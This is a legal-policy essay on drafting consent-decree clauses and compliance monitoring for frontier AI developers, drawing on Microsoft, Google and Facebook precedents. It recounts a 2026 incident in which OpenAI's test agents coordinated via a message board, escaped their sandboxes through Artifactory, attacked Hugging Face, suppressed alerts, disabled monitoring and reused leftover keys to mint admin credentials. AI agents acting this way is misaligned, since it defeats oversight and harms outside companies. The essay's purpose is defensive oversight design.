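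In June 1998 the D.C. Circuit reversed the injunction, partly because Microsoft had not received proper notice of it. The court also rejected both sides' readings of the decree. The government's reading would have outlawed Windows 95, a combination of MS-DOS and the Windows interface that the decree expressly allowed. Microsoft's reading would have permitted the bundle that Novell had complained about.

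The court wrote its own definition, under which a product is integrated if the combination offers advantages that buyers could not get by purchasing the parts separately and combining them. Microsoft needed only a plausible claim to some advantage, because judges are badly placed to evaluate software design. The court's definition was close to the wording that Microsoft had withdrawn four years earlier, so the government might have obtained much the same definition from the start, and could have bargained for a stricter one.

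Lessig, a law professor who was briefly the court's special master in the case, quotes another explanation from Microsoft's lawyer, that the parties had agreed to leave any dispute over integrated products to a separate antitrust suit. The government brought new suits in 1998, which led to a far more detailed judgment in 2002.

In an AI decree, an exception for "safety research" or "internal prototypes" could do the same damage, because a developer can describe nearly any experiment as safety research. The ruling also suggests that judges will be reluctant to decide whether one sandbox design is better than another. They can more easily decide questions of plain fact, such as whether a model connected to an outside computer or whether a report arrived on time.

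### How far the terms may exceed the law

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* that a consent decree can demand more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The firefighters' union, Local 93, had objected that the civil rights statute barred judges from ordering relief for people who had not been victims of discrimination.

The Court answered that any such limit did not apply to promotions the city had agreed to. But it added that a judge is more than "a recorder of contracts", so the terms must still fit the complaint and the law it is based on.

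The scope of the complaint would probably matter most in a settlement with OpenAI. California's suit concerns agents that escaped during tests, poor monitoring and misleading assurances. Rules on containment, logs and incident reports would fit that complaint easily. A duty to test whether models can help someone build a biological weapon would be harder to justify. California could argue that OpenAI's general assurances about safety covered weapons too, but amending the complaint before signing would be safer. A government that settles before it sues can avoid the problem by writing the complaint and the decree together.

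O'Connor (1986), who joined the majority, wrote separately to stress that the holding was narrow. A government would be unwise to treat the holding as permission for any term that both sides agree to. The government should also get the ambitious terms at the outset because, as the Memphis firefighters' case showed, a judge may be unable to add them later if the defendant objects.

Even without a company's consent, the FTC can issue an order that covers more than the original offence, which lawyers call "fencing in". In *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency may "close all roads to the prohibited goal", not only the one the company had taken. In *Telebrands v. FTC* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld an order against the seller of an electronic belt that supposedly toned the stomach. The order covered certain claims about any product the company sold.

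Fencing-in terms must bear a reasonable relation to the offence. Courts consider how serious and deliberate the offence was, whether the company has a record of violations, and how easily it could repeat the conduct with another product. Agents that escape through one package tool could escape through another, so the FTC would have a good argument for a term covering every route out of the sandbox. Such a term can be broad without being vague, as in "No model under test may connect to the internet."

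### Four ways to write a safety duty

A negotiator can define a duty by its outcome, by a process, by a capability threshold, or by reference to the company's own safety framework. The wording in the table is invented.

| Basis | Sample wording | What a judge would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No model under test may reach a computer outside its sandbox. | Whether a model did so |
| Process | Before each test, a named engineer must complete ten listed security checks. | Whether the engineer completed them |
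| Capability threshold | If a model solves half the tasks in a listed hacking test, the company may run it only on machines with no network connection. | What the model scored and where it ran |
| Own framework | The company must follow its safety framework of December 1, 2026. | Whether the company did what the text requires, where the text is definite |

An outcome duty is closest to what the public cares about, and it leaves the engineering to the company. But usually only the company can tell whether a model has escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. A penalty for every escape would give a company a strong reason not to look for them, since the less it monitors, the fewer breaches it will find.

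Companies will also resist agreeing to a strict outcome duty, since nobody can promise that a sandbox has no unknown flaws. A court might not enforce the duty strictly either, because a defendant is in contempt only if it was able to comply.

Process duties let the government act before anything goes wrong. If the engineer skipped the checks, the company is in breach even if the test ended safely. An obvious way to evade the duty is to tick all ten boxes without doing the checks. Even checks done honestly can miss a flaw if the list is out of date. For example, a review of the network settings would probably not have revealed the flaw in Artifactory, the package tool through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

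Thresholds reserve the most expensive precautions for the most dangerous models. But a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer can keep a model below the threshold by giving it too little time, too few tools or poor instructions, or by never running the listed test. A decree can specify the testing conditions and require monthly tests, but it can't easily keep the test from becoming obsolete.

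A clause that required strict containment only after a high test score would have imposed it too late in the July incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were taking tests such as ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. OpenAI was still measuring the agents' hacking ability when they used it on another company. A better clause would presume that a new model is dangerous until a test shows otherwise.

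Binding a company to its own framework is probably the quickest option to negotiate, because the company can hardly call its own rules unreasonable. It would also fit California's case, since the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. In federal court, however, Rule 65(d) requires the order itself to describe the required conduct, so the lawyers should copy the relevant passages into the decree. Many passages are too vague to be worth copying. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" certain risks, a phrase that would be as hard for a judge to enforce as "reasonably designed".

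The developer can also rewrite its framework, so a decree that refers to the framework "as amended" would let it lower its own duties the day before a release. California's 2025 statute on frontier developers doesn't prevent this. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but allows major changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

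A decree can address the risk that a company will rewrite its safety policy by making a dated version of the policy the minimum. The company could add safeguards at any time but would need the attorney general's written consent to remove one. The drawback is that engineers may have to maintain an outdated safeguard while they wait for an answer.

### One clause in three drafts

Suppose that a state wants a developer to stop its models from escaping during tests. The first draft reads:

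> The company shall adequately contain models under test.

This is the LabMD order in a new setting. Each side would hire an expert to testify about what "adequately" means. The parties could also argue over whether a model is contained if it sends a message to another model, and whether a training run is a test. The second draft is more concrete:

> The company shall run every safety evaluation of a frontier model in an isolated environment without internet access and shall monitor it continuously.

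OpenAI could argue that it met most of these requirements in July, even though they look enforceable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) states that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The word "isolated" could cause as much trouble as "integrated" did. A company could also satisfy the monitoring duty by keeping a log that nobody reads.

The third draft defines its terms and sets measurable limits:

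1. A "covered model" is any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or any model made from one, whether or not the company plans to release it.
2. A "test" is any run in which the company measures what a covered model can do or how it behaves, including during training.
3. An "approved connection" is a connection to a computer that the company controls, if the company recorded its address, direction and purpose before the test began.
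4. An "escape" is any transfer of data between a test and anything outside it, directly or through another system, except for the recorded purpose of an approved connection.
5. The company shall prevent escapes. If one occurs, the company shall stop the test within 15 minutes after the escape begins.
6. The company shall log every connection that a covered model makes or attempts during a test, and every alarm. It shall keep the log for five years on a system that no covered model can alter.
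7. If an escape lasts more than 15 minutes, the company shall report it to the attorney general within 72 hours after an employee, contractor or automated monitor first records a sign of it, even if the cause is unknown. The company shall report all other escapes in a monthly list.
8. An escape does not violate paragraph 5 if it depended on a flaw that neither the company nor the software's supplier knew about, and the company stopped the test within 15 minutes. The company must prove both points.

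The computing threshold comes from California's statute on frontier developers. The 15 minutes and the five years are invented, and engineers on both sides would have to agree on realistic figures. The time limit runs from the start of the escape, not from its discovery, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests will probably exceed the limit. The monthly list creates a full count of escapes without flooding the attorney general with urgent reports about small ones.

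Paragraph 6 is a response to OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal AI agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A log is poor evidence of what a model did if the model can edit it.

The exception in paragraph 8 needs the most care. A company can fairly argue that it shouldn't be penalized for a flaw nobody knew about, but a hacking test rewards models for finding such flaws, so an unconditional exception would excuse many of the most serious escapes. The 15-minute condition excuses the company for the flaw but keeps it responsible for noticing what happened next.

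### The third draft applied to July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, along with a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. A clause about "pre-release testing" might not have covered the prototype. The third draft covers both models if their training passed the computing threshold.

The agents' messages would have been the first breach, because they would have counted as an escape before any agent reached the internet. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that the agents were in separate sandboxes but worked together through a message board. OpenAI could have approved connections to Artifactory for downloading software, but the messages had nothing to do with that purpose. A duty that let the company approve connections "for research purposes" might not have covered them.

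*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first indirect internet access to May 26, 44 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI did not stop the tests within 15 minutes, so it could not use the exception, even though the flaw in Artifactory was unknown.

The reporting deadline would have made the biggest practical difference. Jackson and Ford report that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May. Paragraph 7 would have required the company to report this to the state by June 3 at the latest, five weeks before the attack. OpenAI would have had to investigate while there was still time to prevent the attack, even if its report described only some odd messages and the state did not grasp their importance.

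A reporting deadline that ran from the company's discovery of its own responsibility would have been nearly useless. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned it was behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, as TechCentral.ie reports, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. A 72-hour deadline running from that date would have made the report due on July 24, eleven days after the attack ended.

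The facts also reveal a gap. The draft covers the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, because it counts anything outside the test and not just anything outside the company. But in a separate run on the day of that break-in, as Axios reports, another model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator credential. Nothing in the draft requires a company to clean up before it resumes testing. A ninth paragraph could fill the gap:

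> After an escape, the company shall not resume tests on the affected systems until it has replaced every password and key that the model could have reached.

### A model used only inside the company

Suppose the developer uses a model to write code for its own engineers and never sells the model. It is a covered model, but it isn't being tested, so none of the duties apply. It could connect to anything, and the company would not have to log or report those connections.

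Calling all such work a test would not solve the problem. A coding agent often needs software libraries and websites that the company doesn't control, and paragraph 3 would forbid those connections. The company would either refuse to sign or break the decree every day. It is more practical to keep the duties and loosen the list of permitted connections:

> Paragraphs 4 to 9 also apply whenever a covered model can run code or use other software for the company's own work. For such work, an approved connection may include a computer that the company does not control.

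The company could list the connections once for each type of job, so its engineers would not have to fill in a form for every task. But this looser rule gives the company a reason to describe its tests as ordinary work. The decree could prevent that by treating a run as a test whenever the company has switched off a safeguard that it uses in its public products. OpenAI's July runs, which had some safeguards off, would still have fallen under the strict rule whatever the company called them. A judge could decide whether a run was a test by comparing its software settings with those of the public products.

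## Checking compliance with technical experts inside the company

The clauses in the third draft depend on logs that the company would keep. A state attorney general employs few people who could read them, and a log missing a week of entries can look much like a complete one. A decree can provide this expertise through a technical committee, a small group of experts who work inside the company at its expense and report to the government. Microsoft had such a committee from 2002 to 2011, and a judge appointed the first members of one for Google in January 2026.

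### How Microsoft's committee worked

In a larger antitrust case that followed the dispute over its 1995 decree, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, then told the two sides to negotiate, and Microsoft agreed on a remedy with the Justice Department and nine states. Microsoft had already lost when it agreed to let outside experts into the company. A frontier developer that still hoped to win at trial would probably resist such close supervision.

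The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) created a committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Each side could object to the other's choice only if the person lacked the expertise or had a conflict of interest. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before they served, and could not work for one for two years afterwards.

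Microsoft paid the committee's members and their staff, but the plaintiffs approved the terms. If the company thought a bill was too high, it had to persuade the judge, and it would usually owe the committee's legal costs even if it won. This made it hard for Microsoft to weaken the committee by arguing over money.

The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. Its members could interview any employee, copy any document, use any system that employees could use, and study the source code. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach.

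A competitor could take a complaint to the plaintiffs, the committee or Microsoft's compliance officer. Microsoft had 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint sent to the compliance officer, and then had to tell the committee what it had done. The committee investigated the complaints it received, met the compliance officer at least once to hear Microsoft's side, and proposed a solution if it found a complaint justified. The committee could keep the complainant's name secret, which must have mattered to companies that depended on Microsoft.

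The compliance officer was a Microsoft employee who gave every officer and director a copy of the judgment, arranged yearly briefings and kept a record of complaints. Each officer and director had to certify every year that they had read the judgment and knew that disobeying it could lead to a finding of contempt. The states that had refused to settle obtained a similar judgment after a 32-day hearing. Their judgment also required a board committee of at least three directors who had never worked for the company, according to Microsoft (2002).

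The technical committee could not order Microsoft to do anything. Only the plaintiffs could go to court, and they could not use the committee's findings as evidence or call its members as witnesses. *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (Page and Childers, 2007) points out that they could still use the committee's work to find evidence of their own. Keeping the findings out of court may have encouraged engineers to speak freely, but in a contempt case the plaintiffs would have needed other evidence to prove what the committee already knew.

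### The long effort to document the protocols

Most of the committee's work came from Microsoft's duty to license its communications protocols to competitors so that their servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did. These protocols are the rules for the messages that an office computer exchanges with a server when, for example, someone logs in or prints a file. The judgment required Microsoft to make the protocols "available for use by third parties" but did not specify how complete the instructions for using them had to be.

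The government did not expect this to be difficult. When it proposed a similar duty in 2000, it told the court that Microsoft already documented such information routinely. Page and Childers recount that ten technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages, which Microsoft gave to the committee in August 2002. At first the government worried about the license terms, not the quality of the documents. By July 2003 only four companies had signed up for a license.

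In January 2005, almost two and a half years after Microsoft delivered the documents, the government announced that the committee would test the documents by using them. The committee's engineers wrote small programs based on the documents, which should have been easy if the documents were complete. By February 2006, the engineers had reported more than 1,000 problems, and Microsoft had resolved about 300.

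The committee also compared the documents with what Microsoft's software did. According to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the committee installed monitoring software at the company's facilities to record the traffic between computers. A message that did not match the documents revealed a mistake or omission in them. Microsoft had never fully documented the protocols for its own use, and some of the engineers who understood them had left. The company admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the work.

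In May 2006 Microsoft decided to rewrite large parts of the documentation. It agreed to extend this part of the judgment by two years, to November 2009. The U.S. Department of Justice said it did not believe the company had willfully violated the judgment. The modified judgment required Microsoft to keep a named senior vice president, Robert Muglia, in charge of the rewrite. Arnao and colleagues write that Microsoft's documentation program grew from 10 employees to 800 by late 2008, partly because the European Union had imposed a similar duty.

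Kollar-Kotelly reviewed the project in January 2008. In her *Executive Summary* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2008), she noted that everyone had expected the documents by February 2003 and that competitors still had no complete and usable version. "Practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied," she wrote of this duty, though she also praised the company as "overwhelmingly cooperative". The plaintiffs had never asked her to find a breach, because the two sides had negotiated a solution to each problem as it arose. She extended most of the judgment's other terms to November 2009 as well and stressed that this was not a punishment.

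The documents were still not good enough in 2009, and Microsoft agreed to extend the final judgment by another 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*. In December 2010, the committee found far more problems than anyone had expected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) counts 6,018 open problems at the end of that year, many times the previous peak. By April 15, 2011, 561 of the problems the committee had found remained open.

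To finish in time, the committee took over one group of documents and revised them itself. It was then partly checking its own work, which may have made it more lenient. The plaintiffs concluded that the documents were complete enough, and the judgment expired on May 12, 2011, three and a half years later than planned.

### What the committee achieved

The committee showed that the documents were inadequate and helped to get them fixed. Kollar-Kotelly called the committee "one of the most successful aspects" of the judgments. At first, the states that had refused to settle opposed having a committee, but they later hired an expert, Craig Hunt, who worked alongside it.

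The committee succeeded only with many more people than the three in the original plan. It grew to 93 people in three offices, according to the American Antitrust Institute, which interviewed Ron Schnell, the committee's general manager from 2005 to 2011. Microsoft still had more than 400 people working on the documentation in April 2011.

It is much less certain that the judgment restored competition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the case with changing the competitive landscape. By then 49 companies had licensed the protocols, and Microsoft believed 24 of them were selling products. People had downloaded the documents more than 574,000 times. In 2006 the department had also pointed to Hewlett-Packard's plan to ship computers with Netscape as an optional default browser.

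But the browser market had largely been decided by 2000, and servers had played only a marginal role in the trial. In a government survey of companies that had turned down a license, some said they disliked the price or the legal terms, and others said they did not need the protocols. Hausfeld's *Microsoft @ 25* notes that many people criticized the settlement and that its effects remain disputed. Nobody can know how the server market would have developed if competitors had received good documents in 2003.

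Page and Childers also doubt that the number of reported problems was a good measure of quality. A report could concern anything from a spelling mistake to a gap that stopped an engineer from finishing a program. Microsoft suggested in late 2005 that it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use a protocol because of the documents. The count also rose when the committee looked harder, as in December 2010. Anyone who monitors an AI developer will have the same difficulty with a count of escapes.

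The committee was also slow to get results because it could find problems but could not itself punish delay. Schnell recalls that issues that had gone unresolved for years in the American case were settled within days once the European Commission began to impose daily fines. An AI decree would have to work faster than the Microsoft decree did, since a developer may replace a model several times before the experts finish documenting the first one.

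### Google's committee

Judge Amit Mehta decided in September 2025 how Google must remedy its illegal monopolies in search and search advertising, and entered the final judgment on December 5. Google must share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results and ads. Mehta imposed this remedy after a trial, so it is evidence about how to monitor a company but not about what a company will accept in a negotiation.

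The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) follows the Microsoft model closely but corrects some of its weaknesses.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Selection | One by each side, and a third by those two | One each by the federal government, a group of states and Google, and two by a majority of those three |
| Ban on working for the company or a competitor | One year before and two years after | Six months before and one year after |
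| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Committee's findings as evidence | Barred | Allowed when a plaintiff enforces the judgment |
| Public statements by members | Barred | Barred |
| Planned length | Five years | Six years |

Google's committee can study the company's algorithms and source code. It must alert the plaintiffs if Google seems to be evading the purpose of the judgment, even if it has not clearly broken a term. Arnao and colleagues show why this matters with Google's response to a European ruling on Android. Google offered phone users a choice of search engines but made its competitors bid for places on the screen. The auction favored search engines that earned the most from each installation and attracted poor-quality ones. A monitor that checked only whether a choice screen existed would have missed the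 problem.

The committee also has a broader role than Microsoft's committee had. It recommends security standards for the competitors that receive Google's data, and it helps the plaintiffs write the licenses. Google (2025) objected that the plaintiffs' draft would let the committee and the plaintiffs define the company's duties. The final judgment lets Google challenge in court any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. Courthouse News reports that Mehta did not want to referee minor disputes but would hear significant objections.

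Mehta approved the committee's first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd (MLex, *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies*, 2026). Google and the plaintiffs have both appealed, and in March 2026 the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the appeals together (LegalTech Monitor, 2026). In April, Arnao and colleagues wrote that Google had not asked the courts to halt the preparations, so the committee could be ready when Google's duties take effect. They also want the committee to test Google's compliance measures before the company adopts them. Two contributors to their report work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict enforcement.

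### What experts would need to see at an AI developer

A committee at a frontier developer would mostly have to settle questions of fact, such as whether a model escaped and how soon the company stopped it. For each question, the committee would need the company's records and a way to check them against evidence that the company had not written for the committee.

| Record | What it would show | How to check it |
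|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Which models the decree covers, including unreleased prototypes | Compare the list with the use of the company's computer chips |
| Test logs | Every connection a model made or tried to make, and which safeguards were off | Record the same traffic with separate equipment |
| Internal use | Which models can run code for staff, and with which passwords | Compare the list of approved jobs with account records |
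| Incident records | When the first sign appeared and who saw it | Interview engineers and ask the outside companies affected |

The committee needs the list of training runs first, because it can't inspect tests of a model it has never heard of. A company would find it hard to hide a very large run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the decree's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about a month. The committee could ask what any large group of chips had been used for. Copying or modifying a model takes far less computing, so the committee would also have to track where the company stores and runs copies and modified versions.

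To check the test logs, the committee could copy the method that exposed the errors in Microsoft's documents. It would place its own recorder where the sandbox connects to other systems and compare that record with the company's log. If a connection appeared only on the recorder, the company's log would be incomplete or altered. The recorder would have to capture the content of messages as well as the addresses, because the agents' use of Artifactory might have looked normal from the addresses alone.

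The committee could also run unannounced drills. It might start a harmless program that tries to leave the sandbox, then check whether the company stops it within the 15 minutes that the third draft allows. If the company's monitors missed one escape in ten, 20 independent drills would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one failure. A real agent may be much better at hiding than a simple program, so a company that passed every drill could still miss a real escape.

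There is already some evidence that this kind of access works at an AI company. When METR, an outside research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring with deep access in 2026, it found gaps.

Microsoft's competitors could see for themselves that the documents were poor, but nobody outside an AI developer normally sees its tests, so complaints would have to come from inside the company. Employees are the most useful witnesses, and they need a way to reach the committee without going through the company's compliance officer. The Microsoft judgment protected the anonymity of "any third party complainant", which might not include staff. It also let employees bring a lawyer to interviews without specifying whose lawyer. Google's employees may bring their "individual counsel", which is better wording for an engineer whose account could embarrass the company.

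A decree should also let the government use the committee's records in court. By the time of a hearing, the company may have retired the model and rebuilt the sandbox, so the government could not easily gather the evidence again. If the company worries that its staff will stop talking to the committee, the parties could agree to admit the recorded traffic and drill results but exclude interview notes.

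The company will want to limit what the experts can decide, as Google did. The experts could report that an escape lasted 40 minutes, and the decree could then require the company to stop testing. A judge would settle any dispute over what the decree means. This arrangement is safer than letting the experts decide whether a test is "too dangerous", which would give the company an obvious reason to challenge every decision.

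Finally, the decree should make obstruction a separate breach. Arnao and colleagues recount that the French competition authority fined Google for breaking its commitments, including by failing to cooperate with the trustee monitoring them. Under the American judgment, Google violates the order if it doesn't promptly pay the committee's costs. An AI decree could treat a refused interview or a missing log the same way.

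### Secrets, clearances and scarce experts

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. The committee would rarely need a copy, since it could run its checks on the company's own machines. It should also keep its recordings at the company, on equipment the company can't alter, because a separate archive would give hackers another target.

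The secrecy rules in the Microsoft and Google judgments would be too strict for AI safety. Committee members may share what they learn only with the company, the plaintiffs, the court and their own colleagues. Under that rule, a committee that noticed the attack on Hugging Face in its first hours could not have warned Hugging Face. An AI decree should let the experts warn a victim at once. It could also require them to publish a few figures, such as the number of serious escapes and late reports, without revealing how the models work.

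Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may involve classified information. Only the federal government can grant a security clearance, so a state would need its help or would have to find experts who already have one. Most work on containment can avoid this problem, because experts looking for an escape need to know where a model sent data, and they can usually learn this without reading its answers about pathogens.

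The cost of the committee would matter little to a leading developer. If each expert cost $1 million a year, including equipment and support, a staff of 93 like Microsoft's would cost $93 million a year. That is about 12 hours of revenue for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Hiring the experts would be much harder than paying them. Schnell describes the difficulty of recruiting technical talent for the Microsoft committee, and many of the people who understand frontier models best already work for the companies that a committee would supervise.

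Strict conflict rules make the shortage of experts worse. Members of Google's committee can't work for any company that offers a competing generative AI product in the United States until a year after they leave. For an AI researcher, that rules out many of the best jobs. The same ban applies to the committee's staff and consultants unless the judge approves an exception. An AI decree could keep the full ban for the members, who see everything, and set a shorter ban for a specialist who spends a month examining a single system.

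The decree should be stricter than both judgments about committee members' financial interests. The judgments prohibit conflicts of interest in general, but their specific bans cover jobs and expert witness work, not shares. A former employee of an AI company may own shares worth more than several years of a committee salary. Members should have to sell any stake in the developer and its competitors, and disclose research grants or free computing from these companies.

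Schnell believes that AI could speed up future monitoring. A committee could use a model to search millions of log entries for unusual connections, and would then need fewer people. It could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and have its engineers check a sample of the results. It should not use the developer's own model, which might miss or conceal the behavior the committee is looking for, and sending the logs to a competitor's service would expose trade secrets.

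## Checking compliance with hired assessors and company reports

Most settlements rely on an outside firm, known as an assessor, which is cheaper than a technical committee. The company hires the assessor to certify at fixed intervals that the company is complying. Between those reports, the government depends mostly on the company's own statements. The FTC wrote this system into its privacy orders against Google and Facebook, and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states also provides for an auditor. In 2017 an assessor approved Facebook's privacy program for a period in which the company learned that a developer had sold data about millions of its users.

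### How an FTC assessment works

The FTC's 2011 order against Google concerned Buzz, a social network that had enrolled some users automatically. The agency's 2012 order against Facebook settled charges that the company had shared information with app developers after telling users they could restrict it. Each company had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outsider assess it. In Google's case, a "qualified, independent third-party professional" had to certify that the program gave at least the protection the order required (FTC, 2011).

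Google and Facebook chose and paid their own assessors, subject to the FTC's approval, and both picked PwC, a large accounting firm. Google hired it to report every other year for 20 years, according to Benton Institute's *Google tells FTC of progress on privacy*. Facebook's order also ran for 20 years, and its first three assessments were due in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, points out that Facebook had to send the FTC its later assessments only if the agency asked for them. The FTC received the 2015 and 2017 reports, and both times it wrote back to ask how PwC, the assessor, had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. The letters released with Facebook (2015) show that PwC addressed its 2015 answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it to the FTC.

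The public saw only a redacted version of Google's first assessment, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, obtained through a freedom of information request. According to InformationWeek's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions*, the redactions covered how Google stored account data and tested its safeguards, and even some of PwC's conclusions about whether those safeguards worked.

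### A test that the company writes for itself

Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, compared the redacted Google and Facebook assessments with the orders and with professional auditing standards. FTC officials had promised a demanding check, and one predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gray found that both companies had chosen a much weaker review, called an attestation. In an attestation, the company's managers choose the criteria and state that their program meets them, and the assessor looks for evidence that the statement is true.

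Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it, and a process for assessing risks. PwC could confirm much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. Gray quotes a security expert's example of what such a review can miss. An assessor may confirm that a company has a strict password policy, whereas a real security audit would try to set up an account with a weak password.

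She also lists what the assessments seem to have left out. They did not map where users' personal data went or compare the companies' conduct with promises made outside their official privacy policies. Google's first assessment covered a period in which, according to the FTC, the company had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, but the released text does not mention the case. One report used only 30 pages to cover search, email, YouTube and everything else Google did. Its brevity troubled Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, according to the Daily Herald.

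Gray could not read the redacted passages or the contracts between the companies and PwC, so the assessors may have done more than she could see. She also worked for DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, by the time IAPP described her study. But her central point doesn't depend on the hidden text, because PwC wrote in its certificate that it based its opinion on the program described in "Management's Assertion". EY (2022), the accounting firm that assessed Google for 2016 to 2018, still attached a document with that title to its report.

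### Facebook's clean report

In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected information about Facebook users, which Facebook then allowed. The developer broke Facebook's rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook found out in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). EPIC's *FOIA Cases* notes that the estimated number of people affected later rose to 87 million.

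PwC's next report, which covered the two years to February 11, 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout. By then Facebook had known about the sale for more than a year. It is unclear whether anyone told PwC, according to Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018).

PwC could reach that conclusion without falsifying anything. Facebook had defined its program as nine assertions supported by 61 controls, and PwC tested those controls. Suppose one control required every developer to accept Facebook's rules on data. An assessor could confirm that all had accepted them and still not know whether any had sold the data. Facebook had a contractual right to audit developers, but Gray cites a former employee who tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use it. Because the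 released documents hide most of the controls, outsiders can't tell which of the 61, if any, should have detected the sale.

PwC also did not assess businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It reasoned that the order required a privacy program only for Facebook itself. An AI developer could exploit the same gap by moving its riskiest tests to a subsidiary.

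A favorable assessment can make enforcement harder, because the company may use it as a defense. Gray cites the FTC's 2015 case against LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the FTC should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

### The assessor under the 2020 order

After the scandal, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. The assessor must now do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what managers tell it, according to FTC (2019). Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove it. The assessor also meets a committee of independent directors, and managers may not attend, according to JD Supra. The order explicitly requires the assessor to examine WhatsApp as part of the company.

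Facebook still chose the firm, a consulting company called Protiviti, and FTC staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 22, 2021, and ran to more than 230 pages. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, quotes the report's conclusion that the foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It found that Facebook still had to fully establish independent oversight of the teams that built its products.

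The new rules probably explain part of the difference in tone from PwC's reports. Timing may explain the rest, since Facebook had rebuilt its privacy program from scratch and Protiviti examined it in its first months. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that Protiviti had received "extensive access" and that some of Protiviti's comments had led to immediate improvements.

The public learned little more than before. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* redacts even the number of gaps Protiviti found. Swift traces the redactions to a 2019 U.S. Supreme Court decision that makes it hard for an agency to release information a company treats as confidential. An AI decree should therefore list the figures the assessor will publish, so that the company consents to their release when it signs.

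In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings against the company, by then renamed Meta. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed, among other things, to bar new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Meta (2024) replied that gaps do not prove a program ineffective and that misusing the assessment would hurt the agency's later efforts.

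Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force. If every weakness in a report can become a charge, managers will fight over each sentence and engineers will volunteer less information. But if no finding has consequences, the company can leave the weaknesses alone. A 2016 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau order against Dwolla, a payments company, offers a way to avoid both problems. According to Gray, Dwolla had to submit a plan for fixing what the auditor found, and the agency had to approve it. An AI decree could excuse weaknesses that the company repairs by the agreed date and penalize those it hides or ignores.

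The 2020 order also relies on Facebook to report certain incidents in which data leaked to outside developers. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) defines such an incident as one that the company "has verified or otherwise confirmed" and that affects at least 500 users. Because this definition excludes leaks the company hasn't confirmed, it gives the company a reason not to investigate, much as a penalty for every escape would.

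### Microsoft's missing choice screen

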